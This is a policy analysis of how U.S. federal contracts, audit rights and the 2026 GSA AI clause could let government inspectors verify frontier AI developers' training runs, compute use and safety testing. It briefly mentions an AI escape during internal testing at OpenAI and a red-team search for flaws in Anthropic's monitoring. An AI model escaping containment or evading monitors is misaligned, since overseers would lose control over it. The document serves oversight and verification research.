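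This argument is stronger while the frontier AI bills are before Congress. A judge who accepts the major questions doctrine could reasonably conclude that a president was using a purchasing law to get around Congress. The developer could also argue that the government was using its purchases to gain access to unrelated research, which raises the problem of unconstitutional conditions.

The argument against such a clause looks stronger, at least if the clause is broad and a president imposes it on every contractor. A clause would more likely be lawful if it applied only to developers whose models agencies rely on heavily, and only to training that could affect those models or their security. The government would need evidence that other training could have such effects, such as records of incidents in which a failure in one part of a company spread to another. Even this narrower clause would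 not cover everything a verifier wants to inspect, including isolated research projects that a company might wish to hide.

An agency would have an easier time if it negotiated the broad clause with one developer as part of a large contract. It could then rely on its own authority to make contracts for its work, rather than on the president's power to set rules for all government contracts. It would still need to explain why the access served its mission, but a defense agency that depended on a developer's next model could probably do so.

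### What an act of Congress would change

Congress could settle most of the argument about the government's authority by requiring the broad clause in certain AI contracts. The government would no longer have to show that each inspection made purchasing cheaper or more efficient, and a developer could hardly claim that Congress had not authorized the policy. Congress could also authorize subpoenas and fines and fund inspectors. A later president could neglect the inspections but could not repeal the law alone, whereas a president was able to revoke Executive Order 11246 without Congress.

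Congress could also require inspections of developers that have no government contracts. The Fourth Amendment would matter more there, because those companies would not have consented. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let workplace safety inspectors enter a business without a warrant, even though Congress had authorized the inspections. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in 2015 the Court counted only four of them: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

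A federal inspection law for AI might therefore have to provide for warrants. Inspection warrants can be easier to get than criminal warrants, since a neutral inspection plan may be enough, but applying for one takes time and gives the company a chance to object. Congress could avoid some of that delay for companies that sell to the government by requiring an inspection clause in their contracts. By signing, a company would consent to reasonable inspections authorized by the statute.

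## Why most AI purchases fall outside the strongest audit rights

The government has the broadest rights to examine a firm's records when it reimburses the firm's costs. Federal rules forbid agencies to buy commercial products and services that way, and frontier developers sell agencies much the same models as they sell the public. The Pentagon has also dealt with developers through other transaction agreements, which are legally binding but exempt from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Both commercial purchases and these agreements leave government auditors with much less to examine.

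### Buying a model like office software

The rewritten Part 12 in *FAR Overhaul* requires agencies to buy a commercial product or service if one meets their needs. Agencies must also require contractors and subcontractors at every tier to use commercial components as far as practicable, so a model inside a defense contractor's larger system may also be supplied on commercial terms. Defense contracting officers have had to use the rewritten text since February 1, 2026, so the Pentagon and civilian agencies now follow much the same rules.

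Agencies should pay a fixed price for commercial purchases wherever practicable, and they cannot use cost-reimbursement contracts for them. The Cost Accounting Standards normally don't apply to these purchases, so the Pentagon normally can't withhold 5 percent of payments over unreliable business systems.

One exception might affect AI developers. Agencies may treat anything they buy to defend against a cyberattack as commercial, even if it would not otherwise qualify. But if such a contract exceeds $25 million and the agency awards it without competition, the Cost Accounting Standards and the rules on certified cost data can still apply. This would matter mainly for a custom or unreleased model, because a model already sold to the public wouldn't need the cyberattack provision to count as commercial.

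Agencies buy commercial software under the license the seller customarily offers the public, if that license is lawful and meets their needs. They generally can't demand technical information that ordinary customers don't get, which for a frontier model would include nearly everything about how the company trained it. Under Part 12, officials are also to rely on the seller for all the testing needed to show that a commercial service meets the contract. The government can test what the seller delivers, but this doesn't entitle it to a version with fewer safeguards or to the developer's own test results.

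Defense officials can apply commercial terms even more widely. Under Department of War rules, they may treat goods and services from a "nontraditional defense contractor" as commercial even if those goods and services don't meet the usual definition. A nontraditional defense contractor is, broadly, a firm that has not recently done defense work under the full Cost Accounting Standards. Once the Pentagon has bought something on commercial terms, later buyers must normally do the same unless a senior official decides otherwise.

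Defense officers can still ask for uncertified cost figures on a commercial purchase, so a developer might have to explain what it spends on computing. But the rule adds no right to audit that explanation.

### What the Comptroller General can still see

The rewrite kept the Comptroller General's access, which is now in paragraph (t) of clause 52.212-4, the standard commercial terms. The version in the Department of Energy's *Part 12* applies to contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, except those awarded by sealed bidding. As before, it covers only "directly pertinent" records, for three years after final payment, and does not mention interviews or plant visits.

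Contracting officers can adapt much of 52.212-4 to commercial custom, but they cannot negotiate this paragraph away because it implements a statute. They can remove it only if the agency head has waived the right under a procedure in the FAR's part on foreign purchases.

The rest of the clause gives auditors very little. If the government ends the contract early for its own convenience, the firm must justify its termination charges using its ordinary records, but the termination paragraph gives the government no right to audit those records. Changes to the terms also need both sides' agreement, so an agency that decides halfway through a subscription that it wants to inspect something needs the developer's consent.

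Officials get somewhat more access when they pay for commercial services by the hour, which the rules allow only in limited cases. They can examine timecards, staff qualifications and invoices for materials that the government repays at actual cost. The clause lists "computer usage charges" as an example of such a cost. If a developer customized a model for an agency and billed separately for computing, the contracting officer could check those invoices until final payment. The officer could also inspect the work on the developer's premises before accepting it. These rights would not cover the training of the original model.

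### Why an official can't just add an inspection clause

A contracting officer who wants to inspect a developer's training logs cannot freely add a clause to a commercial contract. Part 12 of the FAR lists the clauses that officials may use. Adding another requires either an approved deviation, which can cover one contract or a whole class of them, or an agency supplement that directs officials to include the clause. A supplement is a set of rules that an agency adds to the FAR. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, has had its own AI clause in force since October 2026.

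Even after an agency adopts a clause, senior procurement officials may waive or alter it if it conflicts with customary commercial practice, unless it implements a statute or an executive order. Customers of AI companies do not customarily read training logs, so a developer could ask for a waiver of an inspection clause based only on agency policy, and an official who wanted the model quickly might agree. The DEI clause is safe from this kind of waiver because it implements an executive order, and an AI clause would be safer if it did too.

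### Other transaction agreements

Congress lets the Pentagon use other transaction agreements for prototypes, partly to attract companies that would avoid an ordinary defense contract. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines prototypes to include a pilot or new use of commercial technology, so trying out an existing AI model on a military task could qualify. The usual conditions include either significant participation by a nontraditional defense contractor or at least a third of the money coming from outside the federal government.

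10 U.S.C. 4022 requires a GAO access clause in any such agreement that provides for total payments of more than $5 million. The clause lets the Comptroller General examine the records of every party and of any other entity that takes part in the work. The Pentagon put the $5 million threshold into its regulations in the Federal Register's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2001). The threshold was still in the statute in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*.

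On paper this right is broader than the commercial one, because the statute does not limit it to "directly pertinent" records. A developer would surely argue that GAO still cannot wander through all its files, and the clause in a particular agreement might restore the limit. The right also has several exceptions:

- A firm is exempt if it signed no other agreement giving the government audit access in the previous year.
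- If its only federal agreements in that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, GAO can see only the types of records that those agreements opened.
- The head of the contracting activity can waive the clause in the public interest, after notifying Congress and the Comptroller General.
- GAO's access ends three years after the final payment.

The exemption for newcomers should matter less as developers sell more to the government. One ordinary commercial contract containing the Comptroller General's paragraph would end the exemption for agreements the developer signed over the following year. But the statute applies the test to parts of a company as well as whole companies, so a developer might try to keep the exemption by signing through a new subsidiary.

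The statute on other transactions does not give the contracting officer any audit right, so the two sides can negotiate one or leave it out. Production agreements can lack one too, because the Pentagon can use an other transaction to move a successful prototype into production. It does not have to hold another competition if it chose the original participants competitively. Above $100 million, a senior official must find that using an other transaction for production is essential to critical national security objectives and tell Congress, but does not have to obtain more access to the developer's records.

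### How the Pentagon bought from frontier developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling, as part of a "commercial-first approach" (CDAO 2025). Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. OpenAI had received its award in June, which the Pentagon described as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" in a notice reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. Google and xAI probably received the same kind of agreement, but the Pentagon did not specify the legal form in its July announcement.

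The $200 million figures are a poor guide to what the Pentagon spent. It committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, and the total was still about $2.0 million in March 2026, even though the Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027. HigherGov also lists the agreement's potential value as just under $2 million, compared with $200 million in the notice.

The gap could affect GAO's access, because an agreement worth up to $200 million is far above the $5 million trigger, while one worth $2 million is below it. The statute refers to the payments an agreement "provides for," which probably favors counting the ceiling, but a developer could argue that a ceiling is not a promise to pay. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with U.S. Cyber Command for AI platform training at $3.5 million, which is below the trigger, so the statute did not require a GAO clause.

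On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Anthropic was not included because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

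Officials did not disclose the value of these agreements, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). It is also unclear whether they were commercial contracts, other transactions or something else, so outsiders cannot say with confidence which audit rights came with them. In September, Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the news site The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

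### Large ceilings and one-dollar subscriptions

BP3's *Federal AI Adoption in 2026*, drawing on research from the Brookings Institution and the IBM Center for The Business of Government, reports that funds committed to federal AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. Defense held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9 percent of the potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*.

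Committed funds were only about 8 percent of potential value, so the larger total is a poor guide to how much influence the government has as a customer. Gregory Dawson, one of the Brookings researchers, said the government was still in an experimental phase, as Morrow (2026) reported in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*

The totals also cover much more than frontier models. Almost all the spending fell into two industry categories, "information" and "professional, scientific and technical services." Some of it probably went to contractors to build AI systems, and some of those contracts may reimburse costs and carry full audit rights. A contractor subject to those rights can still use a developer's model under an ordinary commercial license.

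At the other extreme, GSA (2025) announced in August that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. They order it through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts that GSA has negotiated in advance. A one-dollar order is far below the threshold for the Comptroller General's paragraph, and Part 12 does not require written clauses for purchases that small. The catalog contract behind the order may still contain the paragraph. But an agency that wanted more access could withhold at most a dollar, so it would have almost no financial leverage.

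### One developer with three $40 million deals

Suppose a developer has three deals with the Pentagon, each worth $40 million. It researches a new model for military planning under a cost-reimbursement contract, sells a fixed-price subscription to its commercial model, and adapts that commercial model under a fixed-amount prototype agreement. The table is based on the standard terms, with no added inspection clause and no exemption from GAO access.

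| Record | Research contract | Subscription | Prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | Contracting officer, usually through DCAA, under 52.215-2(b); Comptroller General under 52.215-2(d) | Comptroller General, for computing that serves the agency, under 52.212-4(t) | Comptroller General, under the clause required by 10 U.S.C. 4022(c) |
| Training log | The same officials under the same paragraphs, if the contract pays for the training run | Probably nobody; the Comptroller General has an uncertain claim under 52.212-4(t) | Possibly the Comptroller General, under the 4022(c) clause |
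| Internal safety evaluation | Contracting officer under 52.215-2(e), if it supports a report the contract requires; Comptroller General under 52.215-2(d), if directly pertinent | Probably nobody, unless the contract includes a promise about safety; then the Comptroller General under 52.212-4(t) | Possibly the Comptroller General, under the 4022(c) clause |

The computing bill is the easiest record to get. Under the research contract, the government reimburses the developer for it, so an auditor can ask for the usage records behind it. The subscription price doesn't depend on the bill, but the cost of running the model for the agency is still a direct cost, and *Bowsher v. Merck* let GAO examine records of such costs.

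Access to the training log depends on the type of contract. If the research contract pays for a run, DCAA needs some record of the chips and hours involved to check the charge. The subscription gives the contracting officer no right to see the log for the commercial model, even if the developer trained that model in the same building with the same staff. GAO's claim to it depends on whether a court would treat the training as a direct cost of the model sold. GAO might have a better claim under the prototype agreement because the statute's wording is broader. Even then, GAO would have difficulty getting the log of a separate model that the developer never offered the Pentagon.

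Safety evaluations are hard to get under all three deals. Even under the research contract, *Newport News I* would probably prevent DCAA from getting the testers' conclusions, so the government would do best to make that contract require a report on the test results.

A developer that wants to avoid auditors can turn down the research contract and keep the other two. It would give up $40 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on chips, and the Pentagon would still have the developer's models. However, the Pentagon could negotiate explicit access to training logs or safety evaluations in the prototype agreement, because Part 12's restrictions on adding clauses don't apply to it.

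## What access the 2026 government-wide AI clause gives

Government auditors can examine little under a fixed-price AI subscription, and the official who signs it can't freely add an inspection clause. The General Services Administration (GSA) has partly addressed this in the contracts it negotiates. Since October 19, 2026, its new contracts for large language models (LLMs) have had to include clause 552.239-7001, which lets the government test the model it has bought and requires the contractor to report certain changes to it.

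The clause counts as government-wide because other agencies order from GSA's contracts. According to Federal News Network's *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026), GSA wanted it in all the schedule and governmentwide contracts it runs. The clause doesn't cover contracts that the Pentagon signs for itself, such as a prototype agreement with a frontier developer. This exclusion probably leaves out most of the money, because nearly all the potential value of federal AI contracts is in defense.

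### Where the clause came from

The clause implements two memos from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. M-25-22, from April 2025, tells agencies how to buy AI and to prefer American products. M-26-04, from December 2025, tells them how to apply an executive order that lets them buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles." The first draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), spelled out these principles. A model had to be truthful and had to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that didn't favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion." GSA put the government's right to test models in the same paragraph, so checking for political bias was probably one of its main purposes.

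The executive order also protects the clause's terms on bias from being waived to suit commercial practice, so a developer would find them harder to avoid than the rest of the clause.

GSA published the first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026. This followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic." The draft would have let the government use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the company's "discretionary policies." On June 17, GSA proposed a second version with a new title about safeguarding data.

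GSA issued the final version of the clause on September 28 as a class deviation, and formal rulemaking still has to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts. A GSA memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), allows such additions only "with appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in exchange. GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog through which agencies could get ChatGPT for $1.

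In his memo, Koses says GSA does not expect to post marked-up versions of its rule changes, and encourages readers to compare the texts with AI tools. The table below compares the terms that changed most. The June column draws on Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a PubKGroup digest, and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). The final column draws on Will and Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

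| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except incidental uses | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Documents on request | Existing commercial documents that show compliance | Documents, with an exemption for trade secrets | Documents, including testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles |
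| Reports within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Security incidents | Include material violations of the clause |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removing the system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |
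| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every service provider | Duties pass to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

### Testing the model an agency has bought

The right to run tests changed little between March and the final text. An agency can write a benchmark, a set of test prompts with a way of scoring the answers, and run it automatically on the system its staff use. It can test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. For instance, it could check whether a chatbot gives wrong answers about veterans' benefits or will help someone design a weapon.

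GSA's March draft required the contractor to provide tools and interfaces for automated testing. The final clause requires only "best efforts" to provide them, according to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

GSA's March draft also treated the government's benchmarks as government data and did not require officials to disclose them. Secrecy is useful because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. The prompts still pass through the company's servers during a test, but the draft barred the company from training on government data and restricted which of its staff could read it. Those rules would have protected the benchmarks if the company obeyed them.

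The most important limit is that the March draft lets the government test the system only "as deployed and configured for government users". Zava describes the same limit in the final clause and sees it as an advantage for buyers, because a demonstration on a separate version wouldn't show how the service they use behaves. This reasoning is right for an agency choosing a chatbot.

Verifying a developer's safety claims requires more access than the clause gives. The agency has no right to a copy of the model with few safeguards, so a refusal may hide a dangerous ability. It also can't test a model that the developer uses only internally. The public version of a model may behave differently from the government's. And a right to "automated assessments" probably doesn't cover work like METR's three weeks at Anthropic, when a person searched for flaws in the company's monitoring.

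After a bad result, the agency can show the contractor the result and ask for improvements, or stop using the model. It can also end the contract for cause if the failure breaches the terms. The June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, the final clause limits what it pays. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay at most $500,000, even if removal cost the agency $800,000. The developer could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

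### Notice when a model changes

An agency's test results go out of date when the developer changes the model. The final clause therefore requires the contractor to report material changes within seven calendar days of identifying them if they increase bias, weaken safety guardrails, or make the model's answers worse or less truthful. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the company evaluated it, and any harm it found.

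This gives officials a small part of the developer's safety findings, which they would otherwise have trouble getting under a commercial contract. But as Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may have been using the weakened model for weeks by then. A contractor that doesn't look for such changes may have nothing to report.

The testing right partly makes up for this. An agency that runs the same benchmark every week may find that a model has started answering requests it used to refuse. If the contractor has sent no notice of the change, the agency has good reason to ask why. This is a modest form of verification, because officials would be checking the contractor's reporting against evidence they had collected themselves.

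When a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. These periods come before the agency loses the old model, not before the new model's public release. They may be shorter if the contractor depends on another company's model. In that case, the contractor must pass on the other company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available.

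### Documents, logs and trade secrets

The March draft let the government ask for "existing commercial documentation" showing that the contractor complied. This included system cards (summaries of a model's abilities and test results), testing methods, known biases, and any other information needed to evaluate the system's performance and risks. The last item looks broad enough to cover internal safety evaluations, but a developer could have argued that an internal report is not "commercial documentation".

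In June GSA added the exemption for trade secrets. A developer would certainly claim it for source code, model weights and training methods, and perhaps for detailed safety results. Neither Will's report on the final text nor Zava's account mentions the exemption, but it probably survived, since most of GSA's later changes favored contractors. The executive order on unbiased AI also told the budget office to avoid, where practicable, making companies disclose model weights.

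The final clause still requires contractors to provide some documentation on request, including their methods of testing for the unbiased AI principles (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). An agency might learn from this how a developer measures political bias. It would learn much less about how the developer measures a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, unless the developer had already written this up for customers.

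Contractors must also give the agency a summary of the steps the system recorded while doing the agency's work, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. GSA notes that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It could still help an agency discover that an AI agent had opened files it didn't need, if the system recorded that step. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract starts, the contractor can develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer an alternative in the meantime.

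### What companies and scholars objected to

Contractors disliked both the March draft and the way GSA introduced it. According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), GSA proposed it through an update to its catalog contracts instead of ordinary rulemaking and allowed very little time for comments. GSA later extended the comment deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of that update.

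In *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, the law firm Ward & Berry objected to the ban on refusals, arguing that developers build safety mechanisms into a model during training and cannot easily separate them from the rest of it. The draft did not require retraining or changes to the weights, so it was unclear how a developer could comply. By June GSA had dropped the broad license.

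The March draft also made contractors answer for companies they couldn't control. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another company's model, which the firm gets by clicking "accept" on terms it can't negotiate. The firm would have been responsible for the AI company's compliance with the whole clause, but would have had little chance of persuading a frontier developer to open its files.

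The June draft tried to solve this by passing duties down to everyone in the model's supply chain, including its developer. Nvidia, which makes chips and also publishes AI models, objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, called the duties unworkable for companies that publish their models' weights (PSC 2026). Such a company may not know that a contractor is using its model. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

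PSC also urged GSA to clarify the clause's scope, and GSA then did so. The final clause generally excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally. GSA also narrowed the flow-down, so the clause's duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. Contractors must make best efforts to vet those subcontractors.

Procurement scholars and civil liberties groups were more worried about politics. GSA removed most references to the unbiased AI principles from the final text and instead asked for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the original requirement was, technically and contractually.

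Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less satisfied. McSherry accepted that agencies should test for bias, but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose models they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final version was better balanced, but thought an administration could still use it to pressure a vendor.

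This worry is reasonable, because the final clause allows suspension "at any time", while the June draft tied it to performance issues. An agency can therefore drop a model for reasons unrelated to its test results. Any customer wants to be able to stop using software it no longer trusts, but developers who expect officials to use tests against them for political reasons will be less willing to accept deeper inspection. A later inspection clause would therefore need clearer limits on what testers look for.

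### What a verifier can learn from it

The final clause almost certainly gives no right to enter a developer's premises, interview its staff or examine its training records. The March draft contained no such right, and neither Will's report on the final text nor Zava's account mentions one. The critics Will quotes on the final clause do not complain about one, though companies that objected to documentation duties would surely have objected to inspectors in their data centers.

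It therefore does very little to verify how a company trains its models. Even a perfect set of benchmark results would not reveal a hidden training run. GSA also didn't claim ownership of technical data that might help with compute accounting. The March draft excluded token counts (the amount of text a model processes) and processing times from government data, unless they revealed something about the government's use. Even if agencies had those figures, they would cover only the computing used to serve the government.

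Incident reports have a similar limit. The March draft required contractors to keep logs and copies of affected systems for 90 days after a security incident involving government data, so that law enforcement could investigate. Unlike the Pentagon's clause on cyber incidents, it did not give the contracting officer access to those systems. The escape at OpenAI happened during internal testing, so the company would probably not have had to report it under the GSA clause unless government data or systems were involved.

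The new flow-down rule may even let some developers avoid the clause. GSA's final definition of a subcontractor covers only firms that process, transmit or handle government data. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own servers and sells the service to an agency, the cloud company handles the agency's prompts and the developer may never see them. The developer might then have no obligations to the agency under the clause. The definition makes sense for protecting data, but in this case it would leave out the company that knows how the model was trained.

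The clause is more useful for models that a contractor customizes for the government. Under the March draft, the government owned these custom versions, and the contractor had to treat them as confidential. The final clause requires the contractor to delete them when the contract ends, including fine-tuned model weights and any copies or derivatives. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task.) The contractor must document the deletion in writing, but the agency has no obvious way to check that no copy remains on another server.

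The Comptroller General might be able to check whether a developer kept a promise to delete government data and its derivatives, because even the narrowest view of the access right in *Bowsher v. Merck* included records needed to verify a contractor's promises. Such a promise could therefore justify a request for deletion logs. If the developer had used the data to train a later model, that model might count as a derivative, and the Comptroller General could then argue for access to records of what went into its training.

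A developer would oppose such a request, and a court might allow GAO to see only the deletion logs. Still, GSA's clause contains several promises about data and model changes that an ordinary software subscription lacks, and each one gives GAO more to check. The promises wouldn't help with small orders outside the Comptroller General's access, or with a developer that had made none because a cloud company signed the contract.

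## What an inspection clause for frontier developers would have to contain

The General Services Administration's AI clause lets an agency test the model it has bought, but it doesn't give officials access to the developer's data centers or to information about how the company trains its models. A clause that gave both kinds of access would be new, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a detailed one.

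Brundage and colleagues come closest, recommending that governments require an audit before buying AI services for high-stakes work such as health and defense. The government would specify how thorough the audit must be, which risks it must cover and what accreditation the auditors need. But the audit is a condition for winning a contract, and private auditors would do it, so the requirement gives the government no right to inspect for itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends that state governments adopt standard AI clauses, review riskier purchases more closely and require fact sheets from sellers. A fact sheet would help a state choose a product, but it is the seller's own account.

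Most parts of a stronger clause already exist in rules written for other purposes. The table below lists these parts and the gap each one leaves.

| Element | What the clause would provide | Provision to borrow from | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models the agency buys, and all other training above a computing threshold | Executive Order 11246, which covered contractors' separate facilities | The order concerned employment, and President Trump revoked it in 2025 |
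| Records | A log of every large training run and an account of all computing | FAR 52.215-2(b), which makes firms keep cost records | No duty to keep training logs |
| Premises | Entry to offices and data centers used for covered training | 32 CFR 117.7, on security reviews | Applies to cleared companies and the protection of classified information |
| Interviews | Private interviews with current and former staff, and a ban on retaliation | 32 CFR 117.7 for private interviews; 41 U.S.C. 4712 for whistleblowers | Secrecy agreements may keep former staff from talking |
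| Model testing | Tests of unreleased models and of versions with few safeguards | GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Covers only the version that government staff use |
| Notice | Short notice for most visits, none for some security checks | DCSA's security reviews, which can be unannounced | The audit clause allows visits only at "reasonable times" |
| Special inspections | Extra visits after an incident or an unexplained gap in the records | Clause 252.204-7012, on cyber incidents | Covers only incidents that affect defense information or related systems |
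| Flow-down | Access to cloud companies' records of the developer's computing | Clause 52.222-90, which reaches subcontractors at every level | A company that rents out chips for training is often not a subcontractor |
| Duration | As long as any agency uses the model, plus three years | DD Form 441, which binds a company while it holds classified information | Audit rights end three years after final payment |
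| Remedies | Lower payments until the developer complies | Clause 252.242-7005, which withholds 5 percent of certain payments | Normally doesn't apply to commercial purchases |

### Which training to cover

A clause that covered only the model an agency buys would be the easiest to defend in court, but it would miss a training run that the developer had left out of its records. Covering every experiment would overwhelm inspectors with small experiments, so researchers who study AI agreements usually set a computing threshold and ignore whatever falls below it.

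*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes setting the threshold by either the total number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used in a training run or the number a group of chips can perform each second. Inspectors can estimate operations per second by counting chips, but only the total shows how much training a model received. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends ruling out computers that couldn't support a large training run, then checking what the remaining ones are doing. It uses large runs as a stand-in for dangerous ones because nobody understands the dangers well enough to write a precise ban.

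The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other substantial changes. An inspection clause should do the same, or a developer could stay under the threshold by moving work into the later stages. The July text would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, which is a weakness for verification because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

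A reasonable compromise would give inspectors full access to the training, testing and security of the models an agency buys. For the developer's other training above the threshold, inspectors would see only the records of computing use and the security measures, unless an incident or an unexplained gap justified looking further. This would be easier to justify legally than full access to everything.

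### Why training logs need their own rule

The Comptroller General's right to examine records under Federal Acquisition Regulation clause 52.215-2 does not require a firm to keep records beyond its usual ones. A developer probably keeps detailed logs during a training run because its engineers need them to find faults. But it could delete them when the run ends, and the Comptroller General would have no grounds for complaint under that clause.

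An inspection clause therefore needs its own rule on records. For each run above the threshold, the developer would have to record:

- the start and end dates, and the number and type of chips;
- the model it started from, and any training it added later;
- who could copy the weights, and where it stored them;
- how much computing the run used, and how it calculated that figure.

The developer would also have to account every month for all its chips, including idle ones. Inspectors need the total because they can't detect an undeclared run from a log of declared ones.

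A developer could still rewrite its logs before an inspection. To guard against this, the clause could require it to send the government a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The code reveals nothing about the log's contents. It doesn't prove that the log was true when it was recorded, but a developer that wanted to lie would have to do so that same day and keep its story consistent for months.

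Paragraph (e) of the audit clause, which covers the records behind required reports, could be a model for getting access to training logs. The new clause could require a quarterly computing report and copy paragraph (e)'s wording, so that the right to see the logs would follow from the duty to report. It should name training logs explicitly, to avoid an argument about what counts as a performance report.

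### How much access supports which conclusion

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At the second, they work for at least several months. They see samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and its safety documents. They interview staff in several departments and can remove a model's safeguards before testing it. They can repeat some of the company's own tests to check whether it ran them as described.

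Access at the second level could show that a developer followed its release rules, or that it had published only its best results. It couldn't rule out a secret training run, because the auditors assume that what they haven't sampled resembles what they have. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at this level would cost $1 million or more.

At the third level, auditors stay for years, can examine any system or decision, and monitor computing use continuously. Brundage and colleagues think auditors would need this level of access before they could report that no undisclosed run had exceeded an agreed threshold. That finding would still depend on good compute accounting, and very sophisticated deception could defeat it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that this level would cost several million dollars a year, and in January 2026 they thought it might be possible by early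 2027 if significant investment began soon.

A frontier developer or a large agency could easily afford these sums. The danger is that the government will negotiate the second level of access and then claim to have proved something it could prove only with the third.

Equipment may eventually do some of the inspecting. Baker and colleagues describe chips that log their own activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure a data center's power use. They expect that cheats could get around all of these until researchers solve several technical problems. An inspection clause could require developers to install approved equipment once it becomes reliable, just as the security agreement binds cleared companies to later versions of the security rule.

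### Staff, cloud companies and unannounced visits

Interviews can reveal what a company has left out of its records. A large training run needs many people, and a developer that hides the run has to trust all of them. Baker and colleagues think the value of a whistleblower program depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are.

The clause should cover former employees, whom the Comptroller General can't interview under the audit clause, and should bar the developer from using secrecy agreements to stop anyone from speaking to inspectors. Existing law protects contractors' employees from reprisals for reporting a violation of law related to a federal contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An undeclared training run might be neither, so the clause should expressly ban retaliation for reporting one. Brundage and colleagues also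 suggest rewarding people who reveal theft or unaccounted-for computing.

Cloud companies are hard to cover because flow-down clauses apply only to subcontractors on the government's purchase. A cloud company that runs a model for an agency may be a subcontractor, but one that rents chips to the developer for training its next model often isn't. The developer would therefore have to promise to include government access in its leases with cloud companies. Inspectors could then compare the developer's logs with the cloud company's bills, which would show how many chips the developer rented and for how long. The cloud company wouldn't need to reveal what the chips had computed. If the developer owns its data centers, inspectors would have to check the logs against chip purchases and electricity bills instead.

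An agency may also buy a model from a reseller and have no contract with the company that trained it. The clause would then have to require the reseller to get the developer's agreement to inspections. It should exempt developers that only publish their weights and may not know about the sale.

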